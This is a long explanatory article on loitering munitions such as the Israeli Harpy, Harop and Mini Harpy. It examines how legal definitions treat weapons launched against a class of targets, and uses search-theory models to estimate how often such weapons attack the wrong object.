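# Loitering Munitions and Target Selection by Machine Search

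## What does it mean to choose a class and let the weapon choose the target?

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait or search over an area before diving on a target. It is between a cruise missile, which normally flies straight to a place people chose before launch, and a reusable armed drone, which fires its weapons and flies home. Engineers built early models in the 1980s to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Their crews had learned to move the radars and switch them on only briefly, but a loitering munition could wait overhead for one to come on.

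Armies now use loitering munitions for many other tasks, including some they once gave to mortars and aircraft. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton describes weapons as small as a model aeroplane, with flight times from about 15 minutes for the American Switchblade to six hours for the Israeli Harop.

With most loitering munitions, an operator (the person who launches, supervises or steers the weapon) uses video from its camera to find and choose a target, then guides the weapon into it. A minority can search and attack without anyone steering them. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions. People launch such a weapon against a class of object in a given area, and the weapon selects which object in that class to hit.

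### Three ways to attack one radar

Suppose an army wants to destroy an air-defence radar that it believes is somewhere in a wooded valley. It can try to do this in at least three ways.

In the simplest case, which can be called operator selection, the operator flies the munition over the valley, sees a truck with an antenna parked beside a barn, concludes that it is the radar and sends the munition into it. Software may still handle part of the attack. Some drones, for instance, keep following an object after jamming has cut the radio link. But the operator has already chosen the object, and the software only has to track it.

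Under operator approval, software searches the valley and marks the truck beside the barn as a probable radar. The operator looks at the picture and says yes or no. If the answer is yes, a person has considered this truck and agreed to its destruction, even though software suggested it.

With target-class autonomy, the operator enters a target class, which is a category of objects that people approve for attack without naming individual ones (here, air-defence radars). The operator also marks out the valley as the search area, launches the munition and can then turn to something else. At launch, nobody knows whether the valley holds one radar, four or none. The munition dives at anything it detects there that resembles a radar closely enough.

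If the truck is the radar, all three attacks end the same way. They differ in which mistakes would lead to a strike on something else, such as a weather radar on a trailer. When an operator steers the munition, the operator has to misread the picture. With operator approval, both the software and the operator have to be wrong, at least in principle. With target-class autonomy, a mistake by the software is enough.

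### Who does each step

Selecting a target involves several steps, and people do some of them in all three arrangements. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes selection in military doctrine as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages until a few remain that commanders approve for attack. In NATO's version, political guidance first determines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Staff then locate candidates, study them, test the intelligence behind them and check that each is a lawful military objective. Just before the strike, the people carrying it out must confirm that the object they are about to attack is the one their superiors approved.

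Seven steps matter most for a weapon that searches. Before launch, people approve the class of target and write a target profile, which lists the measurable features that the weapon treats as signs of a target, such as the frequency and pulse pattern of a radar's signal. They also set a confidence threshold, which is how close a match must be before the weapon attacks, and draw the area it will search. After launch, a person or a machine must detect an object, match it against the profile and carry out the attack.

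| Step | Operator selection | Operator approval | Target-class autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the class | People | People | People |
| Write the target profile | No written profile; the operator recognises a radar from training | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Set the confidence threshold | The operator's own judgement | People set how close a match must be before the software proposes it | People set how close a match must be before the weapon attacks |
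| Draw the area | People, who can change it in flight | People, who can change it in flight | People, before launch |
| Detect an object | Operator, on video | Weapon | Weapon |
| Match it to the class | Operator | Weapon, then operator | Weapon |
| Attack | Operator gives the order | Operator approves, weapon dives | Weapon |

The upper rows show why Sari resists the idea that an autonomous weapon takes over all of target selection. In a shorter essay, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that choosing the criteria, building the profile and setting the confidence level are human tasks by definition. On this view, the useful question is which tasks people finish before activation and which they hand to the machine.

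The table also doesn't show that the threshold has different consequences in the two modes. Under operator approval, a loose threshold puts more trailers and tractors on the screen, and the operator spends some time rejecting them. Under target-class autonomy, the same setting leads to strikes on them. An engineer could move matching software from one weapon to the other without changing the code or the threshold, and the risk would be quite different.

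An operator who watches the video can draw the search area generously, since a school or a weather station inside it does not get hit merely by being there. If no one is watching, the boundary of the area and the length of the search become the main limits on which objects the weapon can encounter. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for the British campaign group Article 36, starts from a process that runs from sensor to analysis to force without human engagement, within limits on time and area. People set those limits and decide what goes into the profile, but they do not decide which objects the weapon encounters.

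There is no authoritative answer to whether "selecting a target" includes the operator's choice of a class as well as the weapon's choice of an object, and this ambiguity matters once governments start writing definitions. Sari observes that if the term includes both, selection is never fully automatic, since people always do part of it. If it includes only the weapon's choice, selection can be fully automatic, but only because the definition leaves out what people contributed.

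### The American definitions

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

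Under the directive, an operator is a person, so one machine cannot serve as the operator of another. The 2023 version shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new glossary still defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

Target-class autonomy falls on the autonomous side of this line. Operator selection and operator approval do not, because in both a person decides which object to attack. The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous if it attacks by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Such a weapon attacks if the operator does nothing, whereas a weapon that needs operator approval does not.

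The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, stresses that the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technological sophistication. A crude radio receiver wired to a warhead can therefore count as autonomous, while a drone with the best image recognition available can be semi-autonomous, provided a person approves each strike.

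The hard cases concern the phrase "specific target groups". The think tank CNAS (2021) gives the example of an American missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of armoured vehicles. Human operators choose the concentration, and each submunition then searches for a vehicle and attacks it without human involvement. At that stage, the submunition detects, matches and attacks, as a loitering munition does under target-class autonomy. The difference is that people had already identified an actual group of vehicles and sent the missile to it.

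That difference is real but can become slight. Vehicles move while a missile is in the air, and a "group" can be stretched from a column on a road to every tank in a district. If choosing a broad enough group counted as selecting targets, a weapon that searches a whole valley for radars could pass as semi-autonomous. The word "specific" in the directive is the obstacle to that reading. According to Just Security, an update of the directive was pending in July 2026, and people discussing the subject still routinely confused terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

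### The line between a group and a class

Diplomats have since made the same distinction more explicitly. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) meets at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The report is not binding, and the convention's review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. But nearly 130 countries agreed to the report's characterization of these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), including states that disagree about almost everything else on the subject.

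*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL:Talk!, 2026) analyses the wording of paragraph 25 of the report. Under that paragraph, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of" identifying, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without a human operator intervening.

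Read alone, that leaves the old question about selection open. A government could argue that its officers had selected the targets when they typed in "air-defence radars". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' December 2025 draft, already provided that a human operator setting the parameters of the target does not exclude a system from the characterization. The final paragraph addresses the point in two sentences, which distinguish a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, from a "specific group of targets". The word "specific" was a late addition. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation told the chair at the opening meeting of the last session, on 31 August, that adding it might make the text more precise.

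Before the report's adoption on 4 September, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood the phrase. His meaning is clear enough from the machine-made transcript published by the United Nations. A specific group of targets is one determined by the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system determines which objects to attack is not a specific group, so choosing one does not take a weapon outside the characterization.

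In the valley, then, it matters what people have seen. If a reconnaissance drone has filmed five vehicles of a radar battery in an orchard, an operator who sends a munition to hit any one of those five has chosen a specific group. If the operator instead tells the munition to hit any such vehicle in the valley, the operator has chosen a class, even if those five turn out to be the only ones there.

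The statement may carry limited weight because it is the chair's account of a shared understanding and draws a sharper distinction than the phrase it explains. But the chair made it in a formal session and then offered delegations the floor. Only Türkiye spoke, setting out a general position in which it called the characterization descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. No delegation disputed the reading of "specific group".

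A second part of the chair's statement is hard to reconcile with the first. It bases the characterization on what a system can do rather than on its main function or the purpose of its design, and the group had considered proposals framed in those terms without adopting them. But whether five vehicles form a specific group depends on what people did before a particular attack, which does not change what the weapon can do. Suppose a crew takes a munition that can search a whole valley for radars and sends it against one battery that they have watched all morning. The munition seems to fall inside the characterization by its capability but outside it by its use. The emphasis on capability probably favours inclusion, but the statement does not say so for this case. Directive 3000.09 raises a similar problem because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets and a semi-autonomous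 weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator selected, so one munition may fit both definitions.

Sari also finds it difficult to say which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together," is looser. In a networked force, one drone may detect the radar, a computer elsewhere may match its signal, and a munition with no search equipment may make the attack, with the roles changing from one strike to the next. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this and suggests that sensors and computers nobody thinks of as weapons could now count as parts of one.

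### Old weapons, landmines and the complaint about breadth

A common objection to all these definitions is that they cover too much, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue at length in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They find what they call the standard view in the American directive and in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. This view covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, all of which militaries have used for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, has searched for, tracked and fired on incoming threats without operator input since 1980.

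Some of their other complaints are easier to answer. A definition that says only "system" could cover attack dogs or human soldiers, and one that says "can select" might exclude a weapon that has broken down, but a few extra words fix both problems. The complaint about breadth is more serious, and they extend it to the UN text, under which a system built only to shoot down missiles is "capable of" causing loss of life if the wreckage lands on a town.

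Governments and scholars have also proposed stricter definitions of autonomy. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the term "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the same document to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think this uses a definition to settle a question that should be argued. They object on similar grounds to scholars who require that an autonomous weapon be able to change its own internal states or rules, since a weapon that rewrote its own rules could hardly pass the legal tests that all weapons must pass before use.

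The landmine comparison is useful as more than a reduction to absurdity. Atherton calls the radar-hunting loitering munition "a kind of airborne mine", and the two are closely alike in what people decide. People choose what will set the device off and where to put it, but they do not choose the victim. A definition based on who picks the object should therefore put both weapons in the same category, though it would not capture how differently they encounter their victims. A mine stays where people laid it and may remain dangerous for decades, while a loitering munition operates for only hours but searches as it flies and may pass over many objects in that time.

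Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which writers add modules as their purpose requires. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation "without contemporaneous human input". One module covers which functions are autonomous, using the American military sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Another covers whether the weapon attacks people or equipment. Separating the functions helps with loitering munitions, because a drone that keeps following a truck its operator chose is autonomous in tracking, while one that searches a valley for radars is also autonomous in finding. Lundgren and Wood regard tracking a chosen target as much less fraught.

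They propose ten modules, including lethality, swarming and cyber operations, and leave the list open. None records the size of the area a weapon may search or how long it may search. Those seem to be the first two entries to add for a weapon that people launch at a class of targets.

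## How does an anti-radiation loitering munition choose a radar?

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is an anti-radiation weapon, which means it homes in on radar emissions. According to IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets".

Most public knowledge of the Harpy comes from what manufacturers, defence ministries and the press have published. Watts and Bode (2023) used such material to compile *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, which covers 24 loitering munitions. They had never used the weapons or watched a test, and they caution that they cannot tell which advertised features armed forces have fielded. The published accounts are therefore a fair guide to how the Harpy is supposed to work, but poor evidence of how often it works that way.

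### One Harpy mission

Suppose a crew sends a Harpy to the wooded valley to look for air-defence radars. Before launch, people approve the class, set the confidence threshold and draw the area, as with any weapon under target-class autonomy. The Harpy's target profile is a signature library, a set of stored descriptions of radar signals that the weapon compares with the signals it receives. The crew does not have to enter a radar's position. IAI advertises on its website that crews can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location", so the crew needs only a general expectation that the valley holds radars.

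The weapon launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies itself to the search area. On the way, it follows its route and does not choose targets. A crew can send several to cover the same area, and according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, they deploy without overlapping.

The munition circles and scans for signals on radio frequencies that people specified beforehand. It can detect a radar only while the radar is transmitting, so what it can find at any moment depends on the radar crews below.

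When the weapon picks up a signal, it compares the signal with the library. If the match is close enough, the weapon commits to attacking the source and, as Sari notes, no person confirms the match. This step narrows the target from a class of objects to one particular radar. The weapon makes a real choice, in that nobody could have named that radar beforehand, but the choice is narrow. The weapon applies a test that people wrote, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could reject a matching signal because the radar stands in an odd place. If two radars match at once, the weapon needs some way to rank them. Sari lists ranking among the tasks a weapon of this type may have to perform, but IAI's brochure does not explain how the Harpy would do it.

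The weapon then dives, steeply if necessary, with a high-explosive warhead of about 32 kg. Watts and Bode report that if the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off by itself and resumes circling. People wrote that rule before launch, and the weapon only detects whether the signal is still there.

The automatic abort happens only if the radar stops transmitting, so it probably does little to protect bystanders. A hostile crew can save its radar by switching it off in time, but the staff of a weather radar that the weapon has mistaken for a hostile one have no reason to expect an attack. They will probably leave it running, and the dive will continue. The main benefit of the abort is military, because the weapon is not wasted on a spot it can no longer locate by signal and can try again. A crew that saves its radar this way still cannot use it to look for aircraft while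 it is off. IAI accordingly sells the Harpy for the "suppression" of air defences as well as their destruction.

Watts and Bode report that crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, in advance to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen area if it cannot find the target they designated.

### A missile fired at a radar that someone has found

Air forces had weapons that home on radar signals before the Harpy. The United States approved full production of the AGM-88 HARM, a high-speed air-launched missile, in 1983. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* fact sheet says that the missile "can detect, attack and destroy a target with minimum aircrew input", a description that would fit the Harpy almost as well.

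The HARM and the Harpy differ mainly in what people know when they fire. In the standard case, an aircrew fires a HARM at a radar that they or others have already detected, and the missile uses the radar's emissions to hit it more accurately. Sari treats this as delivery against a target that a person has chosen. A Harpy crew may fire without knowing of any particular radar. Brookings adds that a homing missile has only a short flight in which to find its target, while a loitering munition can stay in the air and search for missile sites that nobody has located.

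The boundary is less firm than the two examples suggest. Sari quotes a United States paper on missiles that lock on to a target after launch, which explains that the operator generally fires one when expecting it to find the target "that the operator intends to strike". So the boundary depends partly on what the operator expects, which an inspector could not learn by examining the missile. Sari accepts that a missile becomes more like the Harpy if its crew widens the conditions of release to let it attack any radar of a given type within an area. But the short flight still limits what can go wrong, because the missile has little time to encounter anything other than the radar its crew had in mind.

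### What a longer search adds

According to an account Sari cites, the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and fly more than 300 miles. Palladyne AI, IAI's partner in the United States, now advertises missions of up to nine hours. At the Harpy's published top speed of 185 km/h, a nine-hour flight would be more than 1,600 km long, although a weapon that circles passes over much of the same ground repeatedly.

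The munition can use some of the extra time to search a larger area, which brings more objects within reach. Even if the area stays the same, the number of objects grows, because radars that were silent in the first hour come on in the sixth and vehicles drive in. If a trailer carrying a weather radar arrives in the afternoon, the crew could not have considered it when they drew the boundary that morning.

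The crew's knowledge also gets older during the flight. This includes everything people settled before launch, such as who holds the valley, whether friendly units have moved up and what stands next to the orchard. After eight hours in the air without contact, the Harpy is still relying on that information. Its own information about the target is current because it attacks as soon as it has a match. Sari points out that it therefore does not have to keep track of an object between identifying and striking it.

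Armed forces have the same problem with ordinary target lists, which commanders may approve days or weeks before an attack. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once its formation has deployed elsewhere. Staff can review an entry on a list, and the people carrying out the strike can check the target again. A Harpy without a link to its crew has only its receiver, which can detect that a radar has gone silent but not that the front line has moved.

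### Why radars are an easy class

An air-defence radar is worth attacking because it transmits radio signals and uses their echoes to find aircraft. The Harpy recognises the radar by those same signals, so in Sari's analysis it confirms its target by the feature that defines the target class.

An anti-radiation munition finds a radar by the signal that makes the radar militarily useful. Few other targets can be identified this way. An army attacks a tank because the enemy can fight with it, but a camera detects only the tank's shape, which is much the same if the tank is burnt out or in a museum. A radar that has broken down gives off no signal and does nothing to protect enemy airspace, and a working radar is no more useful if its crew keeps it permanently silent.

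Searching for radar signals also excludes most civilian objects before any matching begins, because farmhouses, school buses and tractors emit nothing that resembles a radar signal. The lookalikes (objects outside the target class that the weapon may mistake for members of it) are mostly other radars, such as those used to track storms, guide ships or control air traffic, and the attacker's own. There are far fewer of these than there are objects that might resemble a truck on video.

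For these reasons, Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of automation and calls the machine's share of the work modest. That is fair for identifying the type of radar that is transmitting, but other questions about the object are harder to answer.

### What the signal does not show

A radar's signal is characteristic of its type and does not reveal its owner. Comparing a signal with the library can establish at most that it resembles that of a certain air-defence radar. Sari's term "hostile emission" also assumes that the radar belongs to the enemy, an assumption people make when they choose the area. This assumption is good if the two sides use different equipment and the front is stable, but poor if both bought from the same exporter or one side has captured the other's radars. Exporters do sell to rivals. IAI, for example, sold the Harpy itself to both China and India.

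The signal also carries no information about the radar's surroundings. It can be the same whether the radar is in an empty field or a schoolyard, and whether its crew is alone or talking to a family that has stopped nearby. A person watching video might see the family, but a weapon that compares radio signals with a library has no data about them. Choosing an area with few civilians beforehand can reduce this danger, but the danger returns if civilians move into the area.

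The weapon's library holds only signals that somebody has already recorded or described, so it may not cover every radar in the search area. If an entry for a hostile radar is missing, the weapon may fly past it, which is a military failure but harms no bystander. If an entry is too broad or the confidence threshold is too loose, the weapon may attack another radar with a similar signal. A looser match may catch an unfamiliar version of an enemy radar, but it may also accept a harmless one.

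A library can also be incomplete because it leaves out radars that are not targets. Sari describes the Harpy's as a library of known hostile signatures. If it holds nothing else, the weapon can establish that a signal is close to an enemy radar's, but not that it is even closer to a weather radar's. Adding civilian and friendly signals would help only with the signals that were added.

These gaps are not unusual for a searching weapon. The Harpy has an easier recognition task than almost any other, but it still depends on what people knew before launch about who owns a radar, what surrounds it and whether the library is complete. A weapon that searches for trucks would have the same gaps and a harder recognition task.

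### From the German DAR to the Harop

West Germany and the United States began work on a radar-hunting drone in the early 1980s. The German version, Dornier's Drohne Anti-Radar (DAR), was to carry stored descriptions of its targets and scan a set area for them, much as the Harpy does. It could fly for about three hours. Dornier built the aircraft but never produced a workable seeker to find the radars. The project ended in 1994, after the Cold War had ended.

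Accounts of the Harpy's ancestry conflict. In one, IAI bought the DAR's design after the German project ended. In another, it bought designs for a similar drone from the South African company Kentron in the late 1980s. IAI first tested the Harpy in 1989, so a purchase after 1994 cannot have been its origin, although IAI may have used German work later. The 2025 brochure's claim of "over 40 Years of field operational experience" also conflicts with a first test in 1989.

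China bought Harpys in 1994 for about $55 million. When it sent them back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004, the United States objected that the weapons could threaten Taiwanese and American forces in a war, and demanded that Israel keep them and cancel the contract. Israel replied that the Harpy was its own design and contained no American subsystems. In 2005 it returned the weapons without the upgrade. Israel lost its standing in the American-led Joint Strike Fighter programme because of the dispute, but was readmitted that November.

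Taiwan later developed a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, to attack radars and air defences. Taiwan's state weapons institute first displayed the drone in 2017 and planned to build 104. Observers called it a near-copy of the Harpy, but institute officials said the resemblance was coincidental. Like the Harpy, it can reportedly abandon a dive when the radar's signal stops, then wait for the radar to come back on. Based on the evidence they found, Watts and Bode say only that the weapon can "possibly" attack without an operator's direct supervision.

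IAI developed two further weapons from the Harpy. The Harpy NG, which it showed in 2016 as air defences became more advanced, flies longer and detects a wider range of radar frequencies. Because it can pick up more kinds of transmitter, its choice of target depends more on the library and the threshold. The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, has cameras and a link to an operator.

| Weapon | First test or display | What it senses | Published endurance | Who picks the object |
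|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1989 | Radar signals | 2.5 hours in an older account, 9 in current advertising | Weapon |
| Harop | 2009 | Video and infrared | 9 hours | Operator, in IAI's usual description |
| Harpy NG | 2016 | Radar signals, over a wider range | 9 hours | Weapon |
| Chien Hsiang | 2017 | Radar signals, video and infrared | 5 hours | Possibly the weapon |
| Mini Harpy | 2019 | Radar signals, video and infrared | At least 80 minutes | Operator or weapon, as an option |

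In 2014 the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, asked why the Harpy was then the only weapon in use that loitered over a wide area to search and attack, even though the technology was decades old and not especially sophisticated. Part of his answer comes from the TASM, an American anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The US Navy withdrew it in the 1990s, reportedly because nobody had worked out how to use it. Officers had to know roughly where the ships were to know where to fire it, and once they knew that, they could use an ordinary homing missile.

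A weapon that searches is therefore most useful between those extremes, when a crew knows the general area of a radar but not its exact position. It is well suited to attacking radars that protect a border or a base. Even against these targets, Scharre expects armed forces to prefer a link to an operator when they can have one. An operator may prevent a strike on the wrong object or a miss that wastes an expensive munition. Scharre's example is the Harop, which put a person back in the loop for choosing and attacking targets. If jamming cuts the link, the armed force still has to decide whether the weapon may choose a target on its own.

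Descriptions of the Harop differ on how far it restored human control. In IAI's account of a mission, which Watts and Bode quote, the operator "uses the video image to select a target, and to attack it". In the current brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the weapon itself seeks targets in an area, locates and identifies them and plans the attack, while a remote operator supervises and can abort. On that description, the Harop's status under the American directive would depend on whether the operator must approve each attack or can only call it off. Watts and Bode also quote analysts who describe the Harop as homing on radars by itself, although Watts and Bode's own entry lists only cameras among its sensors.

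The Mini Harpy is a smaller weapon with both cameras and a radar-signal receiver. Its users can choose whether a person is involved in an attack, because IAI offers both "man in the loop" and "fully autonomous" operation. According to one account in the 2023 catalogue, the weapon could act alone against radars that were transmitting, but needed a person's guidance against anything it found by camera. Watts and Bode also describe an arrangement in which the receiver detects a signal and turns the camera towards it, so that an operator can look at the object before approving the attack. The operator could then see some things the signal doesn't reveal, such as a school next to the radar. But IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types", without distinguishing between the sensors.

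The US military may soon buy these weapons. Singsit (2026) reported in June, in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*, that Palladyne AI is to manufacture all three and market them to the Department of War, the current name of the US Department of Defense. Because it has two modes, the Mini Harpy could fit both definitions in Directive 3000.09.

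## How often will a searching weapon attack the wrong object?

A crew about to launch a Harpy, or a Mini Harpy in its autonomous mode, would want to know how often the weapon hits the wrong thing. The traditional measure of a munition, its probability of kill, does not help much. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, quotes a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc, who objected that this measure does not account for the difficulty of searching tens of square kilometres for a target. It also does not account for other objects the weapon might attack on the way. Over the next decade, Jacques and several colleagues at the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed a better measure.

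### Deriving the model

Suppose a weapon with one warhead sweeps an area A once. The area contains one real target, which could be anywhere in it, and randomly scattered lookalikes with an average density of d per square kilometre. When the weapon meets a lookalike, it makes a false-target attack with probability p. When it meets the real target, it attacks with probability r. Both p and r describe how well the weapon recognises objects, while d and A describe where people send it.

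The weapon destroys itself in its first attack, so if it attacks a lookalike before it finds the target, it never reaches the target. A weapon with unlimited warheads that searched the whole area would, on average, encounter dA lookalikes and attack k = pdA of them.

If the area is divided into n thin strips, each strip has a chance of about k/n of a false-target attack, so the chance that the weapon attacks no lookalike in any strip is (1 − k/n)ⁿ. As the strips get thinner, this approaches e⁻ᵏ, where e is about 2.718.

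This step is the core of the search theory that the American mathematician B. O. Koopman set out in the 1940s, before these weapons existed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains the theory for people planning rescues at sea. A searcher who wanders at random over an area finds a motionless object with probability 1 − e⁻ᶜ, where C is the area effectively swept divided by the area to be searched. The Air Force researchers used the same mathematics to calculate the chance that a weapon attacks something else before it finds its target. Search theorists already knew of that problem, and Koopman was later one of two principal investigators on a study at the consultancy Arthur D. Little that covered false contacts from real stationary objects.

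The real target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the weapon reaches it after covering some fraction x of the area, with every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of getting that far without a false-target attack is e⁻ᵏˣ. Averaged over all values of x, that comes to (1 − e⁻ᵏ)/k. The weapon must then recognise the target, so:

P(right attack) = r(1 − e⁻ᵏ)/k

The weapon attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the target and also rejects every lookalike, which has probability (1 − r)e⁻ᵏ. Whatever probability is left over belongs to false-target attacks:

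P(wrong attack) = (1 − e⁻ᵏ) − r[(1 − e⁻ᵏ)/k − e⁻ᵏ]

The first part, 1 − e⁻ᵏ, is the chance of a false-target attack in an area with no real target. The subtracted part is the chance that the weapon hits the target first when it would otherwise have gone on to hit a lookalike. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) derives the chance of reaching the target, and *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the full set of probabilities.

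### A weapon that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a munition searches the wooded valley, which covers 100 km², for a radar truck. There is one lookalike, such as a lorry of similar size, for every 2 km² (d = 0.5). When the weapon encounters the real truck, it attacks nine times in ten (r = 0.9). It also attacks 2% of the lookalikes it encounters (p = 0.02). These numbers are invented, but they describe a recognition system that most people would call good. They give k = 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.

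| Area searched | k | Right attack | Wrong attack | No attack | Wrong attack if the area holds no radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 50 km² | 0.5 | 71% | 23% | 6% | 39% |
| 100 km² | 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 63% |
| 200 km² | 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% | 86% |

In the 100 km² valley, a weapon that correctly rejects 98% of the lookalikes it encounters still attacks one in 39% of missions. It can have about fifty such encounters there, and the chance of deciding correctly in all of them is only about 36%. Wrong attacks occur in 39% of missions, rather than about 64%, because the weapon often finds the real radar before making a mistake.

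Recognition quality, clutter and area all enter k in the same way, so an engineer who halves p reduces k as much as a crew that halves the search area or picks a valley with half as many lorries. Bringing wrong attacks down to 1% over 100 km² through engineering alone, while keeping r at 0.9, would take a large reduction in p, to no more than about one attack per 2,700 lookalikes.

Jacques calls the product pd the false-target attack rate. He reports that previous analyses had shown it to be the most critical factor in the success of these munitions. In his own example of a 50 km² search, the chance of success starts to fall rapidly once the rate passes 0.01 per km², which is also the rate in the valley. The rate depends on the target and the terrain as well as the weapon. Jacques expects it to be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway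 junction.

Fifty lookalikes would be far too many to assume for a Harpy, which can ignore lorries. But a few close lookalikes can raise the risk of a wrong attack as much as many poor ones. If the valley held two civilian radars on average and the Harpy had an even chance of attacking each, k would again be 1.

The last column matters because a crew may not know whether there is a radar in the valley. If the radar has left, the weapon can hit only lookalikes, and the chance of a wrong attack over 100 km² rises from 39% to 63%. If the crew thinks there is a 50% chance that a radar is there, the chance of a right attack is 28% and the chance of a wrong one is 51%. So the weapon is most dangerous to bystanders when the intelligence behind the launch is poor, which is also when a weapon that can search for itself is most attractive.

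More real targets have the opposite effect. Kish and colleagues also consider targets that, like lookalikes, are scattered at random. If there are t targets per square kilometre, the ratio of wrong attacks to right ones is pd/(rt), regardless of the size of the area. With an average of five radars in the valley instead of exactly one, the same weapon makes a right attack 81% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. A search-and-attack weapon is therefore much more likely to attack a real target when sent against a dense air-defence network than when sent after the last surviving radar.

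### Why a stricter threshold is only a partial answer

Raising the weapon's confidence threshold lowers p, but it also lowers r, because some real radars match poorly when they are half hidden or seen from an odd angle.

Kish and colleagues describe the trade-off with the curve p = r/[c − (c − 1)r], which they adapted from a statistical method for combining studies of medical tests. The number c represents the quality of the sensor and software, but also depends on the weapon's speed and altitude. At c = 1, p equals r and the weapon cannot tell a radar from a lookalike. They set c at 100 and assumed that the weapon would encounter an average of 25 lookalikes in a full sweep. The middle two rows below are their results, and the outer two were calculated with their formulas for a stricter and a looser setting.

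| Chance of attacking the real target when met (r) | Chance of attacking each lookalike met (p) | Right attack | Wrong attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 28.5% | 8.6% | 62.9% |
| 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| 72.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38.1% | 60.7% | 1.3% |

The setting in the third row gives the best chance of hitting the radar, but the weapon still attacks the wrong object in almost a third of missions. Loosening the threshold further makes hitting the radar less likely, because the weapon more often destroys itself attacking a lookalike before it reaches the radar.

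If planners refuse to accept more than a 20% chance of a wrong attack (second row), they give up about five percentage points of right attacks and avoid about twelve points of wrong ones. This looks like a good trade, and it is possible because the chance of a right attack barely changes near the best setting. Further caution sacrifices more right attacks. Moving from the second row to the first avoids another eleven points of wrong attacks but loses about twenty points of right ones, and most weapons then come down without attacking anything.

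The threshold can change during the flight. Kish and colleagues calculated the best schedule and found that, without a limit on wrong attacks, the threshold should loosen steadily. Before the search ends, r reaches 1. On their curve p then reaches 1 as well, so the weapon attacks the first candidate it meets, whatever it is. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. Rosario explains that a munition that has found nothing by the end of its flight is about to be wasted anyway.

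That is sound only if attacking a lookalike wastes a munition and does no other harm, but the attack could also kill people in a lorry mistaken for a target. Kish and colleagues describe a low chance of false-target attacks as "crucial" to making such weapons acceptable to those who use them. As the limit on these attacks tightens, the best schedule varies the threshold less. Varying the threshold brought little military benefit in this example anyway, at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting.

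### Where the assumptions break down

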